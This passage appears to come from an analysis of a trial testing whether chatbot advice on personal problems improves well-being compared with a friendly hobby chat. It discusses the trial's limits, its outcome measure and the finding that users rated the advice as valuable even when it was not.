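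The researchers recruited and paid the participants, most of whom were reasonably well. People who seek advice on their own, perhaps in the middle of a divorce, could benefit or suffer more from it. A few users could also have benefited a lot without much effect on the average. If 5% of users gained half a standard deviation and the rest gained nothing, the average would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations, which the trial could not have detected. Large hidden harms to mood seem less likely, because the share of people who developed notable symptoms of depression or anxiety was similar in every group, at about 6% to 8%. But the researchers had added a filter that blocked potentially harmful replies, so this evidence doesn't extend to chatbots without one.

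The outcome measure may be a bigger problem than any of these. People's well-being scores at different times correlated at 0.89 or more, so the measure mostly captured stable differences between people. Advice that ended a quarrel with a sister might barely change someone's answers to 90 questions about sleep, work, mood and health. Someone who took advice to look for a better job would probably still have been looking three weeks later. Asking users beforehand what would count as success, and waiting long enough for it to happen, could have revealed benefits that this score missed.

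Finally, the hobby chat was a friendly conversation that may itself have helped people for a while, and the trial had no group without a chatbot. The null result therefore concerns what advice on a problem adds to such a conversation. The trial measured this fairly precisely. An average gain over the hobby chat of more than about 0.04 standard deviations in general well-being is unlikely two to three weeks after one session with this model.

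The hobby group's result about self-reports also holds despite these objections. Six in ten of its members said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and those who had were as sure of its value as people who had asked for help with their health, careers or relationships. A trial with a newer model, a longer duration or more troubled users might produce higher figures, but it would still need a control group to show that the advice caused them.
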